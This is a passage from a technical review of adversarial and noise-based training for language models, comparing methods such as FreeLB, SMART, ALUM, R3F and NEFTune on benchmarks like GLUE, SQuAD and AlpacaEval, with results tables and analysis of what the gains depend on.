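It may be less. Most GLUE tasks have only two labels, so there is only one wrong label to target and the tally has no effect. Targeted training still raised accuracy on RTE from 71.2% to 72.6%, so that gain must have another cause. Perhaps it is that the targeted perturbation uses the correct label, whereas a virtual perturbation may push the model towards the right answer. MNLI is a better test because it has three labels, and the gains there were 0.7 points on the matched section and 0.2 on the mismatched one.

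The difference was larger on HANS, a set of inference problems designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. After training only on MNLI, BERT-base scored 55.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 62.0% with FreeLB and 65.8% with targeted training.

### Perturbing the encoder's output

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) investigates why adversarial training helps on some tasks and not on others. A fine-tuned model consists of the pretrained encoder and a small task-specific part, such as a linear classifier, that turns the encoder's output into an answer. A perturbation can raise the loss by changing the encoder's output substantially, or by changing it slightly in a direction the classifier is sensitive to.

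The experiments used cosine similarity to compare the encoder's outputs before and after a perturbation. On MNLI and SST-2, PGD perturbations changed the output considerably, and training on them raised accuracy by about one point. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense test, PGD perturbations changed the output no more than random noise did, although the loss still rose sharply. Training on them lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%. A large increase in loss is therefore not enough to make a perturbation useful for training.

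Their method, CreAT, adds the similarity to the inner maximisation:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta, X+\delta, y) \;-\; \tau\,\cos\big(h(X),\,h(X+\delta)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the encoder's output, and $\tau$ now sets how strongly the search favours perturbations that change $h$. The weight update counts the unaltered and the perturbed input equally.

On five harder tasks covering named entities, dialogue, commonsense and reading comprehension, BERT-base averaged 56.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 58.3 with CreAT. FreeLB's five scores average 56.0, although the published table lists 56.4. FreeLB and CreAT differed most on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, where FreeLB lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.8% and CreAT raised it to 68.0%. On MNLI, CreAT scored 85.3%, slightly below FreeLB's 85.5%.

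Moving the encoder's output is also not enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues removed the loss from the inner maximisation and kept only the similarity term, accuracy on MNLI fell to 83.5%, below the 84.3% of ordinary fine-tuning. On DREAM, a dialogue task, the similarity term alone raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, and both terms together gave 66.4%.

The comparison may underestimate FreeLB on these tasks. Its score on HellaSWAG was 36.6% with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8% with 0.001, so step size determined whether it helped or hurt. The experiments also allowed only one or two search steps. Because FreeLB discards its last search step, a one-step version trains only on random noise, and a two-step version includes only one adversarial step.

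## 2019–2021: Penalising changes in the prediction, in fine-tuning and pretraining

FreeLB teaches a model to give the recorded label for every perturbed version of a text. Other methods from the same period teach it to give nearly the same prediction before and after the perturbation, whatever the label. They keep the ordinary loss on the unaltered text and add a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[L(\theta,X,y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} D\big(p(\cdot\mid X),\,p(\cdot\mid X+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

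$D$ measures how far apart two predictions are, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. The second term is the virtual adversarial loss that Miyato and colleagues derived for unlabelled data.

### What happens when a label is wrong

The two objectives differ most when a label is wrong or debatable. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) gives the label +1 a probability of 0.881 for the input (0.4, 0.2). A perturbation of length 0.1 can raise or lower the log-odds of +1 by up to 0.5. Suppose +1 is correct but an annotator recorded −1.

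| Recorded label | Ordinary loss | Worst loss for that label | Increase | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (correct) | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| −1 (wrong) | 2.127 | 2.579 | 0.452 | 0.015 |

When the label is wrong, the worst perturbation moves the input away from the decision boundary, so the model is trained to label an even clearer positive example as negative. The loss increases six times as much as it does with the correct label. Ambiguous texts have a similar effect. If readers would split four to one over the label, a fifth of such texts will carry the minority label, and that fifth will account for about 60% of the total increase in loss. The KL divergence is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on the label.

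The penalty does not correct the mistake, because the ordinary loss still includes the wrong label. It also stabilises wrong predictions as readily as right ones.

The penalty also shrinks faster as the perturbation gets smaller. Halving its length to 0.05 roughly halves the increase in the first row, from 0.074 to 0.033, but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, from 0.0149 to 0.0035. A method that uses small perturbations may therefore need to weight the penalty heavily for it to have much effect.

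### TRADES: the same penalty in vision

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this objective to defend image classifiers and called the method TRADES. They started by splitting the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across. The ordinary loss controls the first part and the penalty controls the second.

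The two parts can conflict. Suppose a line consists of stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can always succeed. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error rate.

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES did better than PGD training on both clean accuracy (88.6% against 87.3%) and accuracy under attack (49.1% against 47.0%). Raising the weight to 6 increased accuracy under attack to 56.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.9%.

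Raghunathan and colleagues also applied the penalty to unlabelled images, by combining it with robust self-training.

In these experiments, a heavier penalty lowered clean accuracy. The language methods raise clean accuracy with almost the same formula but far smaller perturbations.

### SMART's two parts

In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty when fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa. They used two methods to try to stop a large pretrained model from overfitting a small dataset.

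The first part of SMART is the adversarial penalty, with a symmetrised KL divergence:

$$D(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$$

In the linear example, the two directions give 0.015 and 0.017, which sum to 0.032. For tasks where the model outputs a score, such as sentence similarity, SMART uses the squared difference between the two scores. It gives the penalty a weight of 1, 3 or 5.

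The second part is a proximal term, which discourages each update from changing the model's predictions too much. If $F(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss plus the adversarial penalty, the update looks for

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid X_i),\,p_{\tilde\theta_t}(\cdot\mid X_i)\big)$$

The proximal term compares two models on the same unaltered text, so it involves no adversary. In the simplest version, $\tilde\theta_t$ is the last model. Jiang and colleagues used a running average of past models:

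$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

SMART sets $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards, so each new model contributes 1% to the average at first and 0.1% later. The averaging is essential because SMART takes only one gradient step per update. When that step begins, the current model is identical to the last one, so the divergence between them and its gradient are both zero, and comparing the model with the last one alone would have no effect. The average lags behind the current model and pulls it back towards earlier ones.

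### A very small perturbation

SMART lets each coordinate of the embeddings change by at most 0.00001. The search starts from random noise of about that size and takes a single step. The step can move a coordinate by up to 0.001, a hundred times the limit, so projection leaves most of the influential coordinates exactly at the limit.

A 128-token text has 98,304 coordinates in BERT-base, so such a perturbation is at most 0.003 long. FreeLB's random starting perturbation on CoLA is already about 0.115 long.

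With perturbations this small, the penalty is probably tiny for most texts. If a two-label model gives each label a probability of one half, the perturbation has to shift the log-odds by 0.2 for the symmetrised divergence to reach even 0.01. With a limit of 0.00001 per coordinate, this requires a model so sensitive that a perturbation of length 0.1 could shift its log-odds by about 6. The penalty may therefore act mainly on the few training examples where the model is extremely sensitive.

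### What the ablation shows

SMART improved BERT-base on all eight GLUE tasks that Jiang and colleagues tested. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 84.4% to 86.0% on its mismatched section. The CoLA score rose from 54.7 to 59.1, while SST-2 accuracy barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.0%. The largest gain was on RTE, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, or about 21 more correct answers on the 276 development examples.

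With RoBERTa-large, SMART reached 92.0% on RTE and 91.1% on MNLI, compared with 88.1% and 90.6% for FreeLB, although FreeLB was slightly ahead on CoLA. SMART's single model scored 87.9% on the hidden RTE test set, so the 92.0% development score probably overstates its accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues then removed one part of SMART at a time. The MRPC column gives F1 scores and the others give accuracy.

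| BERT-base with | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Both parts of SMART | 85.6 | 91.7 | 71.2 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 70.8 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 71.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

On RTE, the proximal term alone gives 7.3 points of the 7.7-point gain, and adding the adversarial penalty gives the other 0.4, which is one development example. The penalty alone also gives the full gain, so the two parts are almost interchangeable on this dataset. The pattern is the same on MRPC, the other small dataset, where the proximal term alone gives 1.8 of the 2.3 points.

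On the large datasets, by contrast, removing the adversarial penalty cuts the gain from 1.1 points to 0.3 on MNLI and from 0.6 to 0.2 on QNLI, which has 108,000 training examples. Using the penalty alone keeps nearly all of the gain on both.

These results weaken the theoretical argument from earlier sections that adversarial training should help most when labels are scarce. RTE does gain far more than MNLI, but it gains almost as much without an adversary. This is probably because ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 examples is unstable and anything that restrains the updates helps. The RTE baseline is also low, as it was in Li and Qiu's experiment. The best evidence for the adversarial penalty is therefore its smaller gain on MNLI, which has a large training set and a sound baseline. Even there, the ablation lacks a comparison with a penalty based on random noise, which R3F later provided.

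A second experiment varied the amount of labelled data from SNLI, an inference dataset with 549,367 training pairs. The model was MT-DNN, a BERT model trained on several tasks at once. Adding SMART raised accuracy by 0.6 points with 0.1% of the pairs, 0.8 with 1%, 0.3 with 10% and 0.1 with all of them. The gain shrank as labels became plentiful, but it was always small, perhaps because MT-DNN had already learned inference from other datasets.

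To study ambiguity, Jiang and colleagues also grouped MNLI development examples by how far the five annotators of each example agreed. RoBERTa with SMART beat ordinary RoBERTa in every group, and by more where annotators disagreed more. This fits the argument about debatable labels, but the comparison did not include a model trained on the worst labelled loss, so it can't show that penalising changes in the prediction handles ambiguity better than FreeLB does.

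### ALUM: an adversary during pretraining

Liu and colleagues moved the penalty from fine-tuning to pretraining. Their method, ALUM, perturbs the embeddings of the partly masked text and penalises the resulting change in the model's predictions of the masked words.

A penalty that ignores labels suits pretraining because the word counted as correct is often only one of several good answers. If the hidden word in "the film was ___" is "good", the loss treats "great" as a mistake. Training on the worst-case labelled loss would push the model even harder towards "good", whereas ALUM's penalty only discourages large changes in the probabilities of "good" and "great" when the context shifts slightly. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining benefited from a heavy penalty, and set its weight to 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

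ALUM keeps SMART's limit of 0.00001 and its single search step, but drops the proximal term to save time and uses a curriculum instead. The model trains on the ordinary objective for the first 500,000 steps, then ALUM adds the penalty for another 500,000. An adversarial step requires three forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each for an ordinary step.

Because ALUM takes longer per step, Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT-base for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as ALUM's one million. They pretrained all three models on Wikipedia and then used ordinary fine-tuning. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, each answer is a passage from a Wikipedia paragraph. Version 2.0 adds questions that have no answer.

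| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

On SQuAD 1.1, longer training accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.3-point gain, which leaves 1.2 for the adversarial penalty. On MNLI, the penalty adds 0.8 points. This is stronger evidence than most fine-tuning comparisons provide, because it controls for computing time and the datasets are large. Scores during training support the same conclusion, since the two models separated on MNLI only after ALUM introduced the penalty, and the gap then widened. But the experiment had no control model trained with random noise, so it doesn't show whether the perturbation had to be adversarial.

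Liu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. Without an adversary, this barely changed accuracy, which went from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2. With ALUM, accuracy reached 90.9% on MNLI and 96.6% on SST-2. RTE accuracy rose only from 86.6% to 87.3%, a difference of two examples, and similarity scores on STS-B fell slightly. Adversarial pretraining therefore did not particularly help on the smallest datasets, which is further reason to think that the very large RTE gains in fine-tuning come from stabilising training.

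The ALUM paper offers two explanations for why the method did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but tests neither. The first is that unlabelled text might reconcile robustness with accuracy, as unlabelled data do in robust self-training. The second is that perturbing embeddings might produce inputs closer to the data manifold than perturbing the raw input would, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that perturbed embeddings rarely correspond to text.

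### Gains on ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD

Liu and colleagues reported that ALUM also improved robustness. They relied mainly on results from ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD. BERT-base's accuracy on the ANLI test set was 50.1% with ALUM, 47.4% with ordinary pretraining and 47.8% with longer ordinary pretraining.

The ALUM paper reported a rise from 49.7% to 57.0% for RoBERTa-large, but the true gain may be less than half as large. Its table lists the baseline's results for the three rounds, which average 53.7%, as development scores, while the corresponding table in the SMART paper lists the same results as test scores. If SMART's table is right, ALUM gained 3.3 points on the test set, not 7.3. SMART reached 57.1% with adversarial fine-tuning alone.

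ALUM's gains look much larger on Adversarial SQuAD than on the original questions. Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence, which is chosen based on the model's answers in the AddSent version and at random in AddOneSent.

| BERT-base pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
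| ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |

ALUM scored 1.2 points higher than longer ordinary training on the original questions and more than 4 points higher on each adversarial version, where there was far more room for improvement. As a share of the points that longer ordinary training missed, the gains were 12% on the original questions, 10% on AddSent and 12% on AddOneSent. ALUM seems to have improved the model's reading comprehension in general, without making it especially resistant to distracting sentences.

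An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) applied adversarial training during fine-tuning and got the best scores in its comparison on both adversarial versions. The paper attributed these scores largely to higher accuracy on ordinary questions. A rival system that used WordNet, a database of word meanings, lost fewer points when the distracting sentences were added.

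Neither dataset is an attack on ALUM, because nobody searched for new inputs that would fool it. Nie and colleagues collected ANLI by asking writers to fool earlier models, and the results by round suggest how this could affect the scores. BERT-base gained most in the first round, where the writers' target was a BERT model. RoBERTa-large did slightly worse in that round and gained only in the later two. A new model can avoid some of an old model's mistakes simply by being different, while making new ones that the dataset doesn't test.

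AddSent is closer to an attack because it counts the worst result among up to five variants of a question. It also penalises chance errors, since a person who answers several variants is more likely to get at least one wrong. For this reason, human F1 in Jia and Liang's tests fell by 13.1 points on AddSent but only 3.4 on AddOneSent. AddOneSent is therefore the better test of whether the added sentence misleads a reader.

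### DeBERTa and the scale of the embeddings

A fixed limit on the perturbation allows similar relative changes to each word's embedding only if the embeddings have similar lengths. If one word's embedding has length 1 and another's has length 10, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the first by 10% and the second by 1%. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, observed that embedding lengths vary between words and between models. The variation was greater in models with billions of parameters, and it made adversarial training unstable.

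DeBERTa is an encoder that represents each word's content and position with separate vectors. He and colleagues developed scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT) for its largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. SiFT normalises the word embeddings, adds the perturbation to the normalised vectors and applies a virtual adversarial penalty like SMART's. It is meant to keep training stable when some embeddings are much longer than others. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had also normalised embeddings, but to stop the model from reducing the perturbation's effect by making its embeddings longer.

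With SiFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and became the first single model to pass the human baseline of 89.8. SiFT was only one of many factors in this result, and He and colleagues did not use it for the smaller DeBERTa models.

A comparison on GLUE's development sets shows SiFT's effect more directly. SiFT raised the largest model's average by 0.7 points, from 91.2 to 91.9, whereas increasing the model from 900 million to 1.5 billion parameters added 0.3 points. MNLI accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.0%, the CoLA score from 72.0 to 73.5, and RTE accuracy from 93.9% to 96.5%, or seven more correct answers.

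He and colleagues reported that normalisation substantially improved the results, especially in larger models. But their published scores compare SiFT with ordinary fine-tuning, not with the same penalty on unnormalised embeddings. The scores therefore support adversarial fine-tuning at this scale but don't show how much of the gain came from normalisation.

### Encoder pretraining since 2024

Adversarial pretraining has largely disappeared from the recipes for general-purpose encoders. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) compared the pretraining of BERT, RoBERTa, NomicBERT, ModernBERT and their own model. All five learn by predicting masked words, and none uses an adversarial term. They also pretrained ten models to test successive groups of changes, including new data, tokenisers, optimisers and model shapes, but did not test an adversarial objective. One of the two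 most useful changes was a much larger and more varied text collection, which raised the average GLUE score by 3.6%.

Two recent papers on the training objective, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), instead examine whether encoders should spend part of their training predicting the next word, as text generators do. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish encoder trained this way, reports that the earlier Turkish and multilingual encoders it reviews were all trained only to predict masked words.

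Some specialised work is an exception. *RobustSentEmbed* (2024) trains an existing encoder further while perturbing both token and sentence embeddings, to make its sentence representations more accurate and harder to attack.

Slower training is one plausible reason for the decline. ALUM's adversarial steps take about twice as long as ordinary ones, and for years using more text and training for longer was a simpler way to improve an encoder. That approach may be reaching its limit. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that scores on GLUE and SQuAD stopped improving after one to two trillion. They raised scores further by mixing texts with 5% and 50% of the words masked and by having small models imitate a larger one. Their best model reached 91.0 on GLUE.

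RoBERTa had reached a similar plateau when Liu and colleagues continued its pretraining in 2020, and the adversarial penalty still added 0.7 points on MNLI. It is unclear whether the penalty would do the same for an encoder trained on trillions of tokens.

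## 2020–2026: Whether the gains need an adversary

Adversarial fine-tuning uses extra passes through the model to find the most harmful perturbation. If random noise raises accuracy just as much, those passes are wasted. Miyato and colleagues found random noise clearly less effective than adversarial perturbations when they trained LSTMs on film reviews, and later researchers relied on such results. For example, *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020) gives the weakness of random noise as its reason for using adversarial perturbations with BERT. Results on pretrained transformers have since been less clear.

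### R3F: the same penalty with random noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept SMART's penalty on changes in the prediction but replaced the search with a random draw. Their method, R3F, minimises

$$L(\theta,X,y)+\lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)\big],\qquad P=p(\cdot\mid X),\quad Q=p(\cdot\mid X+z)$$

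Each coordinate of the noise $z$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ or a uniform one between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

A variant, R4F, also constrains the classifier on top of the encoder. It divides each of the classifier's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), that factor is 5, so the weights become (0.6, 0.8) and the margin falls from 2 to 0.4. This is meant to make the penalty on predictions also limit changes in the encoder's output. It can't guarantee this, because the encoder's output could move any distance along (0.8, −0.6) without changing the margin.

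R3F takes little compute. If a backward pass takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, an ordinary update takes as much as 3 forward passes and R3F takes as much as 4. By Aghajanyan and colleagues' count, SMART and FreeLB take as much as 6 with one search step and 12 with three.

Their main comparison on GLUE used RoBERTa-large and reported the best of ten runs. R3F scored 71.2 on CoLA, for example, just above FreeLB's 71.1. But the FreeLB score was a median of five runs, so the comparison favoured R3F. The table below uses medians throughout. The FreeLB column comes from Zhu and colleagues and the other two from Aghajanyan and colleagues.

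| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | R3F | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.8 |

R3F and FreeLB are within 0.6 points of each other on every task, and neither is consistently ahead. R3F's median on SST-2 is lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the R3F paper describes an improvement on every task. SMART is harder to rank. When Aghajanyan and colleagues ran it themselves, its median on MNLI was 90.85, close to R3F's 91.1. But SMART's published score on RTE is 92.0, while the best R3F run reached 88.5.

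The ordinary baseline in the table is stronger than usual because it trained for longer and used a corrected version of the Adam optimiser. These two changes alone raised the median from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA and from 84.4 to 89.1 on MRPC. Against the weaker baseline, R3F would appear to gain 4.4 points on CoLA, but half of that would come from better ordinary training.

R3F's noise is so small that any effect is surprising. With $\sigma = 0.00001$, the noise typically moves a text by only 0.00001 along the direction to which the model is most sensitive. For the symmetrised divergence to reach even 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1 would have to be able to change a two-label model's log-odds by about 2,000, compared with about 6 for SMART.

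Dropout may explain why R3F works anyway. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1. If the two passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even without noise, and the penalty trains the model to predict consistently across dropout masks. Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test this.

### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed an explanation for the gains that does not involve attacks. Pretraining gives an encoder general knowledge of language, and fine-tuning may discard the parts that are not used in the current task. They called this loss representational collapse and argued that methods like SMART and R3F reduce it.

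They tested the idea by probing, which means freezing a fine-tuned encoder and training only a new linear layer for another task. They fine-tuned an encoder on SST-2 and probed it on six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all of them, and R3F or R4F did best, ahead of SMART. They then fine-tuned one model on several tasks in turn and probed SST-2 after each. The scores fell with ordinary fine-tuning but changed much less with their methods. When they repeated a cycle of four tasks three times, R4F again retained more than ordinary fine-tuning.

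These results fit the hypothesis, but R3F's objective has no term that refers to the pretrained model. Its penalty compares the current model's predictions for two nearby inputs, and an encoder that kept only one useful direction could satisfy it perfectly. Any protection against collapse must therefore be indirect.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, tested a method that refers to the pretrained model directly. Their penalty, REPINA, is small if some simple function $\phi$ can recover the pretrained representation from the fine-tuned one:

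$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{X}\big\lVert f_{\text{pre}}(X)-\phi\big(f_{\text{fin}}(X)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

In the strict version, $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, so the representation has to stay where it was. In the flexible version, $\phi$ is a small network, so the representation can shift or rescale as long as it keeps its information.

REPINA was compared with other methods on BERT-large. The probing score is an average over eight fine-tuning tasks, with each encoder probed on the twelve remaining datasets.

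| Method | Mean of seven GLUE tasks | Probing score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| R3F | 77.3 | 38.5 |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings, no penalty | 78.4 | 41.7 |
| REPINA, strict | 78.6 | 48.1 |
| REPINA, flexible | 79.0 | 47.1 |

R3F did not reduce collapse in this experiment, and simply adding noise during training did better on both measures. R3F was also more sensitive to mislabelled data than ordinary fine-tuning, even though its penalty doesn't use labels. Across thirteen datasets, making 10% of the labels wrong cut R3F's mean score from 72.9 to 52.4, while the mean for ordinary fine-tuning fell from 64.7 to 58.0.

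REPINA's results are better evidence that preserving representations helps, but preservation and accuracy are only loosely related. Razdaibiedina and colleagues measured how widely the representations spread over their ten main directions. The strict version scored 134, ordinary fine-tuning 92 and the flexible version 91. The flexible version was the most accurate, even though its representations were no more spread out than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

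Unlike the original, this test used BERT-large instead of RoBERTa-large, cut several training sets to 10,000 examples and kept one learning rate for every method. It also left out SMART and FreeLB, on the grounds that R3F had already beaten them, so it does not show whether a true adversary reduces collapse. Other explanations focus on different internal features of the network. For example, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) linked "more specialized" neurons to better generalisation.

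### NEFTune: larger noise and no penalty

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied random noise to instruction tuning, in which a text generator learns from examples of requests and good answers. Their method has no penalty. It adds noise to the embeddings and trains on the ordinary loss. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers per embedding, the model receives

$$X'=X+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u$$

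where each entry of $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1. This is FreeLB's random start with $\alpha$ as the radius, so its typical length is again $\alpha/\sqrt3$, however long the text is. A longer text therefore gets less noise per token. With $\alpha = 5$, a 50-token text receives noise of length 0.41 per token and a 512-token text 0.13.

NEFTune is equivalent to FreeLB with a single pass, and the main difference is that its noise is larger. FreeLB's radius on CoLA was 0.2, while NEFTune sets its noise level $\alpha$ to 5, 10 or 15. For a 512-token text in LLaMA-2-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, $\alpha = 5$ moves each coordinate by up to 0.0035, about 350 times the scale of R3F's noise. Even so, in 5,200 training examples, every noised embedding was still closest to its original token at $\alpha$ up to 15.

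Jain and colleagues evaluated the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate on all four training sets:

| Training set | Ordinary | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

NEFTune improved how the model answered but barely changed its scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

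The improvement might only reflect longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. On Alpaca, the average answer grew from 375 characters to 1,062. Jain and colleagues tested this explanation by making an ordinary LLaMA-1 model write more.

| LLaMA-1 trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary, prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
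| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Forcing the model to write longer answers recovers only about a fifth of NEFTune's gain. Prompting it for a fuller answer recovers just over half, so NEFTune may work largely by increasing the model's tendency to elaborate, which a prompt can also do.

The measured gain also depends on the judge. With ChatGPT in place of GPT-4, the Alpaca gain shrank from 35 points to 14. In a small study, the researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and ordinary training in 30, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, NEFTune's win rate was 75%, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison.

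Overfitting is a plausible explanation. The model trained without noise reproduced more of the exact wording of its training answers. Adding noise during training raised the loss on the Alpaca training data and slightly lowered it on Evol-Instruct, which the model had not seen. Alpaca's answers average only 270 characters, so a model that copies their style will give short answers. Jain and colleagues acknowledged having no conclusive explanation for the method's success.

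The gains were much smaller in a later experiment where the training answers were already long. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, had GPT-3.5 improve them, and trained three models on them with and without NEFTune. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a stronger opponent, NEFTune raised the win rate of LLaMA-2-7B from 6.0% to 7.9%, while the length of its answers hardly changed. The gains were only 0.2 points for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for LLaMA-2-13B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, two models improved slightly and one got slightly worse.

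Noise in the text itself can have a similar effect. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) trained models on instructions with misspellings or missing words, without using an adversary to choose the edits. Some models became more accurate on clean instructions, though the benefit varied.

### Direct comparisons between noise and an adversary

Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with a tuned version of FreeLB and found that NEFTune's noise performed better. Cohen and colleagues ran similar comparisons in 2026 with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most of a model and trains a small number of weights. They trained their models on only 200 examples.

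| Model and test | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B, judged answers | 62.3 | 67.5 | 63.5 | not tested |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SQuAD (exact match) | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TweetQA (F1) | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 66.7 |

Noise scored higher than FreeLB in the first two comparisons and seven points lower in the third. On BLESS, where the task is to identify how two words are related, Cohen and colleagues' one-step adversary scored 89.8%, the same as ordinary training, while NEFTune scored 89.1%.

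Differences in the experiments could account for much of this disagreement. For example, NEFTune's noise is much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. In a 512-token text, the noise has a length of 2.9, but its component along the gradient is only about 0.002. NEFTune therefore moves the input very little in the direction to which the model is most sensitive, and any benefit has to come from small disturbances spread over very many directions.

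Pretraining could also narrow the gap between noise and an adversary. Miyato and colleagues' LSTM was pretrained on film reviews, while RoBERTa and LLaMA were pretrained on far larger collections and may need only a mild regulariser to retain what they learned. This would explain why SMART's proximal term, which has no adversary, worked almost as well as the full method on small datasets. But no experiment has compared noise with an adversary while varying only the amount of pretraining.

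The consistency penalty is a less convincing explanation. R3F, which has the penalty, and NEFTune, which does not, both beat their baselines, and in Razdaibiedina and colleagues' experiment noise worked better without the penalty. Finally, the measured outcomes differ. Judged answers score higher when they are full and fluent, and a model can learn to write this way by overfitting less to short answers, while accuracy on a test like CoLA depends on where the model sets the boundary between two labels.

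### Why language might differ from vision

Researchers have proposed at least four reasons why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on images and raise it on text, and some have stronger evidence than others.

**Small perturbations** are the best-supported explanation for the contrast between vision and language. The vision experiments aimed at defence, so they used perturbations large enough to matter to an attacker. The language experiments aimed at accuracy, so researchers chose the size that gave the highest scores on ordinary text and would rarely have published results from a harmful one. In both fields, size determined whether training helped or hurt, as the results of AdvProp on ImageNet and FreeLB on HellaSWAG showed. The difference in goals therefore explains part of the contrast.

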